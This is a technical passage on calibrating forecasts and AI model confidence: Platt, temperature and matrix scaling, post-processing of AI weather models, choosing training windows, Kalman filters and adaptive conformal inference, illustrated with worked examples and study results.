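### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

Corrections for classifiers and language models usually start from a probability, which has to stay between 0 and 1. The standard methods therefore convert the probability to odds (0.95 becomes 19 to 1) and take the logarithm. The result can be any number, so a regression can shift and stretch it freely.

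Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, fits

corrected log-odds = A + B × raw score

to past outcomes. It is a close relative of MOS with a single predictor, applied to a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose the raw score is itself a log-odds and the fit gives A = −0.5 and B = 0.5. A raw probability of 95 percent becomes 73 percent, and 50 percent becomes 38 percent.

Temperature scaling has just one coefficient, the temperature T. Before a classifier or language model assigns probabilities to its options, it gives each option a score, called a logit. The developer divides all the logits by T. With two options and T = 2, odds of 19 to 1 become √19 to 1, or about 4.4 to 1, so a confidence of 0.95 falls to 0.81. With four options, if the other three share the remaining 0.05 equally, 0.95 falls to 0.72. Developers choose the T that minimises the average of −log(probability given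 to the correct option), which is a proper score. Temperature scaling changes the model's confidence but not its answers, because dividing by T never changes which option has the highest logit.

Temperature scaling has only one coefficient, so it carries little risk of overfitting but can correct few kinds of error. When there are two options, a predicted probability of 50 percent stays at 50 percent whatever the temperature. If only 38 percent of the cases that a fraud detector scores at 50 percent are fraudulent, correcting the error requires the constant term from Platt scaling.

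Isotonic regression uses no formula and assumes only that a higher raw score should never mean a lower corrected probability. Suppose a language model gives 100 answers at each of four confidence levels, 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, and gets 55, 70, 66 and 80 of them right. The middle two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and assigns both 136/200, or 68 percent. The corrected probabilities are then 55, 68, 68 and 80 percent. The method can follow any rising curve, but it needs more data than a formula with one or two coefficients, and here it no longer distinguishes the 70 percent answers from the 80 percent ones.

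How well a single temperature works depends heavily on the data used to fit it. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the expected calibration error of four models with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They fitted the temperature once on questions of the same kind and once on Alpaca, a general question-answering dataset.

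| Model | Raw | Temperature from similar questions | Temperature from general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 |

The matched temperature improved all four models, and for Llama it removed seven eighths of the error. The mismatched temperature left two of them worse than with no correction. Jin and colleagues take this as a reason to adjust the model during training instead. A meteorologist would more likely conclude that each type of question needs its own fitted correction, as each season does in MOS. That works only if the developer can identify a question's type and has a record for that type.

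### Whether repeated answers can serve as an ensemble

At T = 2, 95 percent confidence in a yes-or-no answer always becomes 81 percent, whether the question concerns a famous battle or an obscure one. In weather forecasting, EMOS avoids this uniform correction by using each day's ensemble spread, and its extended versions add other predictors.

Extra predictors can help a great deal, but some methods benefit more than others. When Lakatos gave the neural network 41 inputs instead of only the ensemble's mean and spread, its 96 percent intervals at stations with records shrank from 8.2 to 5.9 degrees, and coverage fell only from 96.7 to 95.5 percent. A version of local EMOS that selected automatically from the same inputs had intervals about as wide as before.

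For a language model, adding predictors is straightforward on paper. A developer can extend Platt scaling to

corrected log-odds = A + B × (log-odds of the stated confidence) + C × (agreement among repeated answers) + …,

with further terms for the type of question or the length of the answer. The agreement term is the obvious substitute for ensemble spread. To compute it, the developer puts the same question to the model several times and counts matches. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) uses the share of all answers, including the main one, that agree with the main one. If two of three extra answers match it, the share is 3/4. A second language model judges whether differently worded answers mean the same.

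An alternative is semantic entropy, which *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes as a measure of how much the answers vary in meaning. It is zero when every answer means the same thing. Both measures can mislead when a question has several correct answers. For example, a model asked to name a novel by Dickens could give five different titles and be right every time.

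The substitution may fail mainly because repeated answers, unlike the members of a weather ensemble, can all share one mistake. They draw on the same stored knowledge and differ only because the model picks its words partly at random.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two confidence signals on 100 trivia questions, using two models from different families. Agreement with three extra answers was informative, with an AUROC of 0.765 for one model and 0.790 for the other. Asking the models for their confidence worked much better, at 0.956 and 0.937, and mixing the two signals in fixed proportions gave no reliable improvement. The extra answers unanimously supported four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

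Seventeen errors are too few to settle the matter. Three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement, so agreement can rank answers only coarsely. A fixed mixture also differs from a regression with fitted weights. The unanimous errors are a more serious problem than the scores, because no coefficient on agreement can separate them from correct unanimous answers.

Stated confidence is not always as good as it was for those two models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), the small model Gemma 3 4B gave nearly all its answers the maximum confidence, and the AUROC was 0.554, barely better than guessing. Agreement between repeated answers could more easily outperform stated confidence for a model like this. In the same paper, the model answered 2,000 questions ten times each. It was right all ten times on 48 percent of them and wrong all ten times on 36.5 percent.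 The number of correct answers out of ten predicted correctness almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999, but counting them requires the answer key, which isn't available in deployment. A developer can observe whether the answers match each other, but ten wrong answers may all be different or all repeat the same mistake.

The evidence on average calibration is more favourable. For open-ended trivia questions, Jin and colleagues also measured confidence by the share of matching answers. Before any correction, calibration error averaged 0.085 across the four models and ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. So agreement can be roughly calibrated on average even when it doesn't reveal confident mistakes.

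On this evidence, agreement is worth including as one predictor among several, with a coefficient fitted to checked answers, but it shouldn't be given the role that s² has in EMOS. It also requires several runs per question, whereas the method of Zollo and colleagues described earlier needs repeated answers only during fitting. Whatever the predictors, the developer should choose the prompt's wording before fitting and keep it unchanged afterward. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the reported confidence changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and it crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4 to 9 percent of answers.

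### A weather service's correction, applied unchanged to an AI model

The most direct test of whether these methods carry over to AI is *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (2025). Trotta, Johnson and colleagues work at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, which corrects its physics-based forecasts with a software system called IMPROVER. They ran the same system, with every setting unchanged, on the single-forecast version of AIFS, ECMWF's AI model, adding only a step to convert the AIFS grid into a format the software could read. For comparison, they also corrected ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast and its physics ensemble.

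The data covered March to July 2024. The first month served only to build up a record, which left about 16 weeks for evaluation at 569 weather stations. The system corrected temperature, dew point (a measure of humidity) and wind speed for up to ten days ahead, in two main stages:

1. It computed the average error over the previous 30 days, separately for each grid point and lead time, and subtracted it. For temperature, it had already adjusted for differences in altitude.
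2. It turned the forecast into probabilities of exceeding a series of thresholds, and corrected those probabilities against what had happened after similar ones.

The second stage needs an extra step when a model gives only one forecast. If AIFS predicts 20.5 degrees, the naive probability of exceeding 20 is 100 percent, which leaves nothing to calibrate. IMPROVER instead assigns a value between 0 and 1 based on the forecast's distance from the threshold, perhaps 0.6 here. It then sorts the past 30 days of these values into seven groups, compares each group's average with how often the temperature actually exceeded the threshold, and joins the seven points with straight lines. If the temperature exceeded 20 degrees in only 45 percent of the cases in the group averaging 0.6, a new 0.6 becomes 0.45. This method is similar to isotonic regression.

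The correction improved AIFS about as much as it improved the physics models. In some cases the gain was equivalent to more than a day of lead time, so a corrected five-day forecast, for example, was at least as accurate as a raw four-day one. After the first few days, corrected AIFS was clearly better than the corrected high-resolution physics forecast for temperature and dew point. For those two quantities, its probabilities also scored about as well as those of the corrected physics ensemble early in the forecast, even though AIFS supplied only a single forecast. Blending all three models improved the results further.

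The correction also left some errors. It was trained on a gridded estimate of the weather rather than on station observations, and that estimate has its own biases, so part of the bias at the stations remained. AI developers face the same risk when they fit a correction to a grading model's outputs and then serve human users. The remaining bias also changed with lead time. Trotta and colleagues suggest that this may be because the newest usable outcome is older for long-range forecasts. The test covered one country from autumn to midwinter and did not include rainfall forecasts. A later Bureau report, *Machine-Learned Forecasting and Post-Processing* (2026), found that RainForests, the Bureau's machine-learning correction for rain, also works on AIFS.

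IMPROVER's correction worked on AIFS without changes because it does not depend on how the raw forecast was produced. It needs recurring errors and a record of them, and AIFS has both. AIFS's grid is more than twice as coarse as that of the high-resolution physics model, and its training favours smooth maps that lack local detail. A local correction removes the kinds of error that result.

### EMOS on AI ensembles

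Studies in 2026 extended the test from single AI forecasts to AI ensembles. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* fitted EMOS at each UK site on forecasts from October 2024 and evaluated it over the following three months. The CRPS improved at every lead time, by a similar amount for the AI ensemble and a Met Office physics ensemble.

Kocsis and Baran's global wind study shows how much correction can matter. Both raw ensembles had a worse CRPS than a crude forecast made from the station's 50 most recent wind readings. After correction with EMOS, both were significantly better than that forecast for up to 11 days ahead. The AI ensemble scored about 4 percent worse than the other ensemble before correction, but afterward the gap was significant only for the first four days and on day 15. Neither corrected ensemble was perfectly calibrated.

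AI ensembles probably need correction for reasons beyond the local effects that weather stations record and a coarse grid can't show. In *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026) evaluated AIFS and two Google models, GenCast and NeuralGCM, mostly against the reconstruction of past weather on which the models had trained. Most of the intervals were still too narrow. EMOS generally brought coverage closer to the target without reaching it, though Asch and colleagues note that a more thorough search for its coefficients might have done better.

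Much of the gain comes from widening the spread. *Xaurora* (2026) rescales the members of its AI ensemble by an amount that depends on the variable, spatial scale and lead time. Maps of a single member look almost the same before and after rescaling, yet the CRPS for temperature improved by up to 15 percent. The largest gains were at short lead times, where the raw spread was furthest below what it should have been.

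All of these results depend on an archive of the model's past forecasts, which a new model may not have. *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa* (2025) corrected the rainfall forecasts of ECMWF's physics model and of the AI model FuXi with a form of isotonic regression that yields a full probability distribution. It could not do the same for GenCast, which had too few past forecasts to fit the regression.

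## Choosing how much past data to use

A short training window lets a correction follow changes in the forecast model and the weather, but its coefficients are estimated from few cases and fluctuate from one refit to the next. A long window gives steady coefficients, but they may reflect a forecast model that the weather service has since replaced or a season that has ended.

### When old cases still help

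Suppose the valley forecast's errors vary independently around its bias, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The average error over n days then typically differs from the true bias by 2/√n degrees, which is 0.32 degrees for 40 recent days and 0.14 degrees for 200 days.

Now suppose that 160 of the 200 days predate a change that moved the bias by δ degrees. Four fifths of the long window describes the old bias, so its average is off by 0.8δ on top of the noise. The expected squared errors are

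40 days: 4/40 = 0.10

200 days: (0.8δ)² + 4/200 = 0.64δ² + 0.02

The long window wins as long as 0.64δ² stays below 0.08, which means a shift of less than about 0.35 degrees.

| Shift in the bias (degrees) | Typical error of the estimate, 40 days | Typical error, 200 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.81 |

The threshold equals √(4/40 + 4/160), which is the standard error of the difference between the new days' average and the old days' average. So a shift just large enough to make the old data harmful is about as large as the noise in measuring it. The developer can't reliably detect such a shift, but loses little by missing it. Even with a shift of 0.7 degrees, about the smallest that a conventional test would flag, keeping all 200 days raises the corrected forecast's typical error from 2.02 to 2.08 degrees. A shift of 3 degrees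 would raise it to 3.13, but the developer would soon notice a shift that large.

The developer can also keep only some of the old cases. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed for regression models that the best training set can include data from before a break. In the valley, after a shift of 0.5 degrees, 40 new days plus 10 old ones give a typical error of 0.30, only slightly better than the new days alone. Finding the right number of old days also requires the date and size of the break, which developers rarely know.

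Often the bias drifts instead of jumping. If it drifts by d degrees a day, the average over n days lags by about dn/2. The expected squared error is then d²n²/4 + 4/n, which is smallest when n³ = 8/d². The best window is 43 days for a drift of 1 degree in 100 days, and 200 days for a drift ten times slower. The 43-day window happens to be close to what Gneiting and colleagues found when they introduced EMOS. Their forecasts improved substantially as the window grew to 30 days, were best between 30 and 45, and then slowly got worse, presumably because the bias changes with the seasons.

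All these calculations assume independent errors, but weather errors persist from day to day, which favours longer windows. If each day's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous day's, 40 days carry about as much information as 13 independent ones, and the threshold rises from 0.35 to about 0.6 degrees.

### Forty days against four years

Lang, Lerch and colleagues (2020), in *Remember the past*, compared windows on real forecasts. They fitted EMOS to ECMWF's 50-member temperature ensemble for 12 to 72 hours ahead, at 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Five stations lie in plains, five in the foreland of mountains and five among the mountains. Each station got its own fit, under four training schemes:

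- **Sliding window:** the most recent 40 days, with a new fit every day.
- **Penalised update:** the same 40 days, but the search for new coefficients starts from yesterday's values and stops after one step, so they can't move far.
- **Same-season window:** the most recent 40 days, plus the 81 days centred on the same date in earlier years. With four years of data this gives roughly 300 cases.
- **Smooth model:** a single fit to four full years, with coefficients that vary smoothly through the calendar year.

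The data ran from March 2010 to March 2019. On 8 March 2016 ECMWF gave the ensemble a finer grid. Lang and colleagues chose this upgrade from several because it changed the height of the model's terrain, which was likely to shift the temperature bias. They used three setups, in which the upgrade fell outside the data, between the training and test data, or within the training data. The table compares the CRPS of the two multi-year schemes with that of the sliding window.

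| Position of the change | Plains and foreland | Alpine stations |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the data | Multi-year schemes better | Better, by the widest margin |
| Between training and test | Still better | No advantage |
| Inside the training data, two years before the test | Still better, by slightly less | Better again |

Overall, the multi-year schemes improved the CRPS by a median of about 3 to 5 percent. The coefficients at Hamburg show why. They hardly varied through the year under the multi-year schemes, but under the sliding window they swung widely without a clear seasonal pattern, so most of the variation the short window picked up there was noise.

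Terrain height probably explains the exception in the mountains. In a plain, coarse and fine grids have nearly the same ground height. If the finer grid moved the model's ground by 10 metres, the bias would shift by less than 0.1 degrees, and the old data would remain useful. In the Alps, a finer grid resolves valleys that the old one had partly filled in. Moving the ground by 100 metres there would shift the bias by about 0.65 degrees, which is above the threshold in the valley example. In the first weeks after the change, nearly all the same-season cases came from the old version, and the smooth model, fitted once, was trained only on data from that version. After 40 days, the sliding window contained only data from the new version. In the third test, about half of the smooth model's training data came from the new version, which roughly halves the error from the old terrain, and more data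 was again an advantage.

The penalised update performed worst of the three alternatives. It improved forecasts little in the plains and foreland and made the alpine forecasts worse in all three tests. Some of its coefficients adapted slowly as the seasons changed, and Lang and colleagues suspect that one step a day was too few. An earlier study had found that the method helped with rainfall, so this result is stronger evidence against using it in this setting than against the method in general.

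These results come from one upgrade of one ensemble, and Lang and colleagues warn that others may turn out differently. But they had chosen an upgrade that should make old data less useful, and keeping that data still gave better forecasts on average in the plains and foreland groups, which make up ten of the 15 stations.

Baran and Mihalina also got better results with the longer record, using neural networks for temperature at 122 European stations. A network trained once on all of 2017 had a CRPS of 0.949 in 2018, while one retrained every day on the latest 40 days had 1.009 and the raw ensemble had 1.198. The daily network's intervals were also wider, at 7.9 degrees instead of 6.6. That network was smaller, however, so the shorter window explains only part of the gap. Forty days at 122 stations and 20 lead times give nearly 100,000 cases, but cases from the same day share the same weather,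 and 40 days cover only a fraction of the year.

### When a short window is the better choice

Sometimes no long record exists. When Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's AI and physics ensembles, the AI ensemble had been running for only five months. They used 60-day windows because 30 days gave unstable corrections beyond day 10 of the forecast, and a much longer window would have left few days for testing. ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May 2026, before the AI ensemble had run for a year. Lang and colleagues themselves consider the sliding window good enough for anyone with less than a year of data.

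Short windows also suit simple corrections in fast-changing conditions. In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) study stock returns, where conditions change faster than in weather. They prove a bound on prediction error with three terms: how far the best model of the chosen type is from the truth, how noisy its coefficients are, and how much the most dissimilar period in the window differs from the present. A more flexible model reduces the first term but increases the second. Only a longer window can then reduce the second term, but it tends to increase the third, so the developer has to choose flexibility and window length together. In their stylised example, ignoring constants, a drift rate of 0.0001 per period gives a best window of about 100 periods for a straight line and about 250 for a flexible curve.

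They tested this on 17 US industry portfolios. During three recessions, a linear model trained on the latest 64 months beat a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the full history in more than half of the industries. They also built a procedure that compares candidate models in pairs, on a stretch of recent data chosen separately for each pair, and eliminates the losers. In the 1990 recession it explained 2.7 percent of the variation in returns. The shortest fixed window explained 0.9 percent, and the medium and long ones did worse than a forecast of zero. But even in finance, a long history was a serious handicap in only that one of the three recessions. The best long window explained 11.7 percent of the variation in 2001 and 3.9 percent in 2008, close to the procedure's 12.5 and 4.1 percent.

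*Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compared windows of 100 to 2,000 cases for an AI model that detects unusual data. After an abrupt change, the model with a window of 2,000 adapted more slowly than the one with a window of 100 but ended up more accurate. The model with a window of 1,000 recovered much sooner than the one with 2,000 and ended up second most accurate. The final system therefore combines models with windows between 1,000 and 3,000. The experiment retrained the detector itself, which has far more coefficients than a typical correction, so a correction should need fewer cases.

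### Training on similar past cases

The same-season window selects past days by date because the date is a rough guide to the weather. A developer can also select days by the weather itself. To correct the forecast for a clear night in the valley, the developer would average the forecast errors from past clear nights, whenever they occurred. Meteorologists call these past cases analogs. Lang and colleagues note that analogs can capture errors that depend on the weather pattern, which no window of consecutive days can do.

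The method leaves few cases to learn from. If the developer requires similar cloud, wind and time of year, and each requirement keeps a fifth of the remaining nights, only 8 of 1,000 nights are left. Lang and colleagues also note that defining similarity is far from straightforward, and they left analogs out of their comparison. When there are few cases, the previous section's regression with cloud cover as a predictor makes better use of the record, because every night helps to fit it.

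A further compromise keeps old cases but gives them less weight, as Canada's weather service does around model upgrades.

### Seasons in the use of AI

Nobody seems to have repeated Lang and colleagues' comparison on a language model, so the following analogy is untested. A season here is a recurring period whose dates the developer can know in advance and during which the model's errors differ from those at other times.

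A weekly cycle is the simplest case. If people ask about work on weekdays and hobbies at the weekend, a 42-day window gives each day of the week equal weight, unlike a 40-day one. Exam periods recur yearly. Suppose a tutoring assistant states 90 percent confidence and is right 85 percent of the time in ordinary weeks, but only 65 percent during six weeks of exams, when the questions are harder. On the first day of exams, a correction with a six-week window still gives 85 percent. It reaches 65 percent as the exams end, then understates the assistant's accuracy for weeks. A correction fitted to last year's exam period would have started at 65 percent.

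Product launches come at irregular dates, so the developer would match data by time since launch. For example, the correction for the first two weeks would be fitted on the first two weeks of earlier launches. This is less reliable than matching by calendar date, because the questions differ with each new product.

Past data is usually harder for AI developers to use than for weather services, because AI models change more from year to year. The ensemble at Hamburg stayed similar enough for four-year-old forecasts to be useful, but an assistant that answered last year's exam questions has probably been through several versions since. To use data from last year's exam season, the developer would have to run the old questions through the new model. Alternatively, the developer could record why the errors differ. If the assistant does worse in exam weeks only because more of the questions are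 hard, a correction that uses question type as a predictor doesn't need to include the time of year.

### How many labels a correction needs

Right-or-wrong outcomes are noisy. When a model is right 80 percent of the time, a single outcome has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. If we repeat the valley calculation with that figure, adding 160 old labels to 40 new ones helps unless the model's accuracy at a given confidence has moved by more than about 7 points. With 1,600 old labels and 400 new ones, the threshold is about 2 points. A developer with more new labels therefore has less reason to keep old ones.

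The number of labels needed also depends on the number of coefficients. Temperature scaling has one coefficient, however many answer options there are. Vector scaling gives each of k options its own multiplier and constant, for a total of 2k coefficients. Matrix scaling computes each option's new score from the scores of all the options, which takes k(k + 1) coefficients. It can account for a classifier's tendency to mistake wolves for dogs, for instance, and it can change which option scores highest.

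Developers minimise log loss when they fit temperature scaling. Under a standard large-sample approximation, fitting p coefficients to n labels adds about p/(2n) to the log loss on new cases. An added loss of 0.01 corresponds to misstating a probability of 81 percent by about 5.5 points. The table shows how many labels are needed to keep the added loss to 0.01. The larger counts are slightly too high because some of the coefficients are redundant.

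| Correction | Coefficients, 4 options | Labels | Coefficients, 100 options | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Vector scaling | 8 | 400 | 200 | 10,000 |
| Matrix scaling | 20 | 1,000 | 10,100 | 505,000 |

Halving the 5.5 points takes four times as many labels.

Experiments also show that unrestrained matrix scaling is risky. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) corrected seven kinds of classifier on 65 datasets. A good implementation of temperature scaling lowered the log loss by 0.015 on average. Plain matrix scaling raised it by 0.064 on average and worsened results on almost half of the datasets. On an image benchmark with 100 classes, it raised the log loss of five networks by 8 to 38, which makes the corrected probabilities worthless.

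Their remedy is to fit a temperature first and then add the other coefficients, with a penalty for moving away from it. With k options and n labels, the penalty strength is k/n for each option's own multiplier and constant, and k(k − 1)/n for the links between options. For four options and 100 labels, these strengths are 0.04 and 0.12, and with 10,000 labels they are a hundred times smaller. The correction therefore stays close to temperature scaling when labels are scarce and becomes more flexible as they accumulate. It lowered the log loss by 0.021 on average and beat every other method tested. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) likewise describes matrix scaling as harder to fit on small samples but competitive with temperature scaling once carefully penalised. For yes-or-no outcomes, Berta and colleagues found that corrections with one, two and three coefficients did about equally well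 on small samples, and that the third coefficient, which adds a curve, helped on larger ones.

There is less evidence on language models. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) fitted a penalised matrix scaling with 20 coefficients to three versions of Qwen3-8B, using 200 labelled four-option questions. The expected calibration error on 800 other questions fell by 40 to 64 percent, from 0.101 to 0.060 for the base version. Returns diminished beyond about 200 labels, a fifth of the 1,000 in the table. The lower number is plausible given the penalty and the large initial error, but it comes from one small study of one model.

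A team that checks 10 answers a day has 50 labels within a week, enough for a rough estimate of the temperature. Within three weeks it has 200, enough for a better estimate or a cautiously penalised matrix. An unpenalised matrix on four options needs 1,000 labels, which would take 100 days to collect. If the provider replaces the model every three months, the team will never collect that many for one version and should stay with the simpler corrections.

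## Updating the correction as outcomes arrive

A sliding window adapts to change by refitting the correction to recent stored cases. With a 40-day window, each error counts fully for 40 days and then not at all. Weather services also use methods that store only a few numbers and update them whenever an outcome arrives.

### The decaying average

The simplest of these methods tracks a single bias:

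new bias = (1 − w) × old bias + w × latest error

The error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the developer subtracts the estimated bias from the next forecast. Suppose w, the weight on the newest error, is 0.02 and the estimated bias in the valley is −3 degrees. If today's forecast turns out 8 degrees too cold, the new estimate is 0.98 × (−3) + 0.02 × (−8) = −3.1 degrees.

The latest error has a weight of 2 percent, the one before it 1.96 percent, and the weights keep shrinking for older errors but never reach zero. After a sudden shift, the estimate reflects a fraction 1 − 0.98ⁿ of the change after n cases, which is half after about 34 cases and 90 percent after 114.

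The US weather service has used this method on its global ensemble since 2006. Its Environmental Modeling Center sets w at 0.02, which it equates with roughly the past 50 to 60 days of information. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2007), in *Implementation of bias correction scheme on KMA's operational global ensemble prediction system*, tried several weights on South Korea's ensemble and also found that 0.02 worked best. The method needs no archive because the service stores one number for each variable, place and lead time.

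Choosing w involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of a window. If the valley errors vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, the estimated bias typically differs from the true bias by 2 × √(w/(2 − w)) degrees, even when the true bias is constant.

| Weight w | Cases needed to absorb half a shift | Typical error of the estimate when nothing changes (degrees) |
|---|---|---|
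| 0.01 | 69 | 0.14 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 0.20 |
| 0.10 | 7 | 0.46 |

The weight usually has to be smaller for an AI system's confidence, because right-or-wrong outcomes are so noisy. If an assistant states 90 percent confidence, each right answer counts as an error of −10 points and each wrong one as +90. When its true accuracy is 80 percent, a weight of 0.02 makes the corrected confidence fluctuate by about 4 points through chance alone. A weight of 0.005 halves the fluctuation, but the correction then needs 138 checked answers to adjust for half of a shift, which would take about two weeks for a team that checks ten answers a day.

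### The Kalman filter

A fixed weight is a poor choice at the start. If the estimate begins at zero and the true bias is −3 degrees, a weight of 2 percent takes 34 days to correct half of it. The Kalman filter, a method for tracking a changing quantity through noisy measurements, calculates a new weight for each case. It stores the estimated bias and also a variance P, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. Each case takes four steps:

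1. Add a drift variance Q to P, because the true bias may have moved since the last case.
2. Set the weight k = P/(P + R), where R is the variance of the noise in a single error.
3. Move the estimated bias by k times the difference between the latest error and the old estimate.
4. Multiply P by 1 − k, because the estimate is now more certain.

In the valley, R is 4. Suppose P also starts at 4 and the true bias drifts by a random step of about 0.04 degrees a day, so that Q is 0.0016. The first error then gets a weight of 1/2, the second about 1/3 and the third about 1/4, much as in an ordinary average. After about 100 cases the weight settles near 0.02, and the filter becomes a decaying average. If the bias drifted by 0.2 degrees a day instead, the weight would settle near 0.1.

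The same steps can update all the coefficients of a regression, which Kalnay calls adaptive regression. Kalnay tested it on the eight US stations from the summer of 1997, with the model's temperature as the only predictor. After the first few days of updating, its typical error was 3.07 degrees. It achieved about four fifths of the reduction in mean squared error that MOS achieved there with several years of training data. Kalnay concludes that the filter adapts quickly to model changes and persistent weather regimes but is generally less accurate than a regression on a long record.

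The noise variance R can differ from case to case, which may be useful for AI. Suppose a developer has both expert verdicts and users' thumbs-up ratings, and the ratings have four times the noise variance. Once the filter has settled, if an expert verdict has a weight of 0.02, a rating would have a weight of about 0.005, so one verdict would count about as much as four ratings. This use is untested, and it only helps if the ratings are unbiased.

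The developer still has to supply Q and R. R is easy to estimate from the scatter of past errors, but Q is harder to estimate because slow drift looks similar to noise. The filter follows the noise if Q is too high and adapts too slowly if Q is too low.

### Adaptive Bias Correction

A more elaborate system also learns how much history to use. Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Bias Correction for Improved Subseasonal Forecasting*, built it for forecasts two to six weeks ahead, where weather models have little skill left. The corrected forecast is the plain average of three simpler ones:

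- **Dynamical++** takes the model's forecast, subtracts the average of past forecasts for the same time of year and adds the average of what then happened. It can use only the same calendar date or up to 35 days on either side, and it can average forecasts issued on up to 42 dates.
- **Climatology++** ignores the model and forecasts a historical average for the time of year.
- **Persistence++** fits a regression at each location on recent observations, the historical average and the model's forecast.

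For each new forecast, the first two components use whichever settings had the lowest error over the previous three years. All three train only on outcomes that forecasters would already have had. When the forecast is for average temperature in weeks 3 and 4, the newest past forecast they can train on was issued 30 days earlier.

Mouatadid and colleagues tested the system on the mainland United States from 2018 to 2021. They measured skill by how well forecast departures from normal matched observed ones, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

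| Model and quantity | Raw skill | Gain from correction |
|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, temperature | 0.18–0.25 | 60–90% |
| ECMWF, precipitation | 0.11–0.15 | 40–69% |
| CFSv2 (US model), temperature | 0.08–0.17 | 109–289% |
| CFSv2 (US model), precipitation | 0.05–0.07 | 165–253% |

The percentages are large partly because the starting values are small. But the adaptive correction also beat ECMWF's own method, which subtracts the average error found in 20 years of reforecasts. For precipitation in weeks 3 and 4, skill was 0.21 with the adaptive correction and 0.15 with ECMWF's method.

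Mouatadid and colleagues identified climate conditions that favoured the adaptive system, and at least two of these held for 81 percent of the forecasts. For those forecasts its skill was 0.22, compared with 0.13 for the simpler correction. Their figures imply that the simpler correction did better on the rest, with skill of about 0.24 against 0.15. They chose the conditions and measured the benefit on the same four years, so switching between the two corrections would probably gain less in practice.

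The system also left some bias in ECMWF's precipitation forecasts, which were 8.1 millimetres too dry on average before correction and 6.2 after. Mouatadid and colleagues suggest that recent regional changes in climate may explain such remaining biases, since the correction learns from earlier years.

### Adaptive conformal inference

The methods above move the centre of a forecast. Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) adjusts the width of its intervals, using only a record of hits and misses. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it, and Asch and colleagues explain a version that works directly in degrees:

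1. Take the raw 90 percent interval and add padding c to each side.
2. When the outcome arrives, record whether the padded interval contained it.
3. After a miss, increase c by 0.9 times the step size. After a hit, reduce c by 0.1 times the step size.

With a step size of 0.5 degrees, a miss adds 0.45 degrees to the padding on each side of the interval, and a hit subtracts 0.05. Suppose the padding is zero, the raw interval is 18.4 to 21.6 degrees and the temperature reaches 22.3. This miss raises the padding to 0.45, so the next day's raw interval of 17 to 20.4 becomes 16.55 to 20.85. Nine hits in a row bring the padding back to zero, and further hits make it negative, which narrows raw intervals that were too wide.

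The long-run guarantee follows from adding up these changes. If M of the first T forecasts miss, the misses have added 0.45 × M degrees and the hits have removed 0.05 × (T − M). The total change in the padding is

c at the end − c at the start = 0.5 × (M − 0.1 × T).

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum, because all the values between the first and the last cancel. Dividing by 0.5 × T gives

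M/T − 0.1 = (c at the end − c at the start)/(0.5 × T).

The left side is the gap between the actual miss rate and the 10 percent target. The numerator on the right stays bounded because the padding cannot grow or fall forever. Once it exceeds any possible error, every forecast is a hit and the padding has to shrink, while an interval narrowed to nothing always misses, so the padding has to grow again. The gap therefore goes to zero as T grows. If the padding starts at 0 and ends at 2 degrees after 400 forecasts, there were 44 misses, or 11 percent.

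The argument requires no assumptions about the weather, the model or how either changes, but this generality makes the guarantee weak until many forecasts have been made. The original version of ACI adjusts the miss rate it aims for and sets the interval from the matching quantile of past errors. Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005, so one miss lowers the rate from 0.1 to 0.0955. Their bound on the gap between the observed miss rate and the original target is then 181/T, which allows a gap of 18 percentage points after 1,000 forecasts and 1.8 after 10,000.

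In practice ACI did much better than the bound. Gibbs and Candès replayed the 2020 US election night by predicting Joe Biden's vote count in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone. A method with a fixed target fell well below 90 percent coverage whenever the count reached a new time zone, while ACI stayed close to 90 percent. They also predicted the volatility of 12 stocks. For the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed method failed during the 2008 financial crisis, but ACI did not.

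### What the guarantee leaves out

ACI does not guarantee coverage for the next case. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a forecaster can reach the long-run target with intervals that use no information about the data. For example, an interval that includes every temperature on nine days and an empty interval on the tenth give exactly 90 percent coverage. ACI can behave somewhat like this. In the original version, 23 misses in a row push the target miss rate below zero, so the next interval includes every possible value.

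Liang and colleagues judge a method by how far its chance of a hit is from the target at each step. Their alternative checks for drift and discards old calibration data when it detects some. Its guarantees are stronger but require cases to be independent, which successive days of weather are not.

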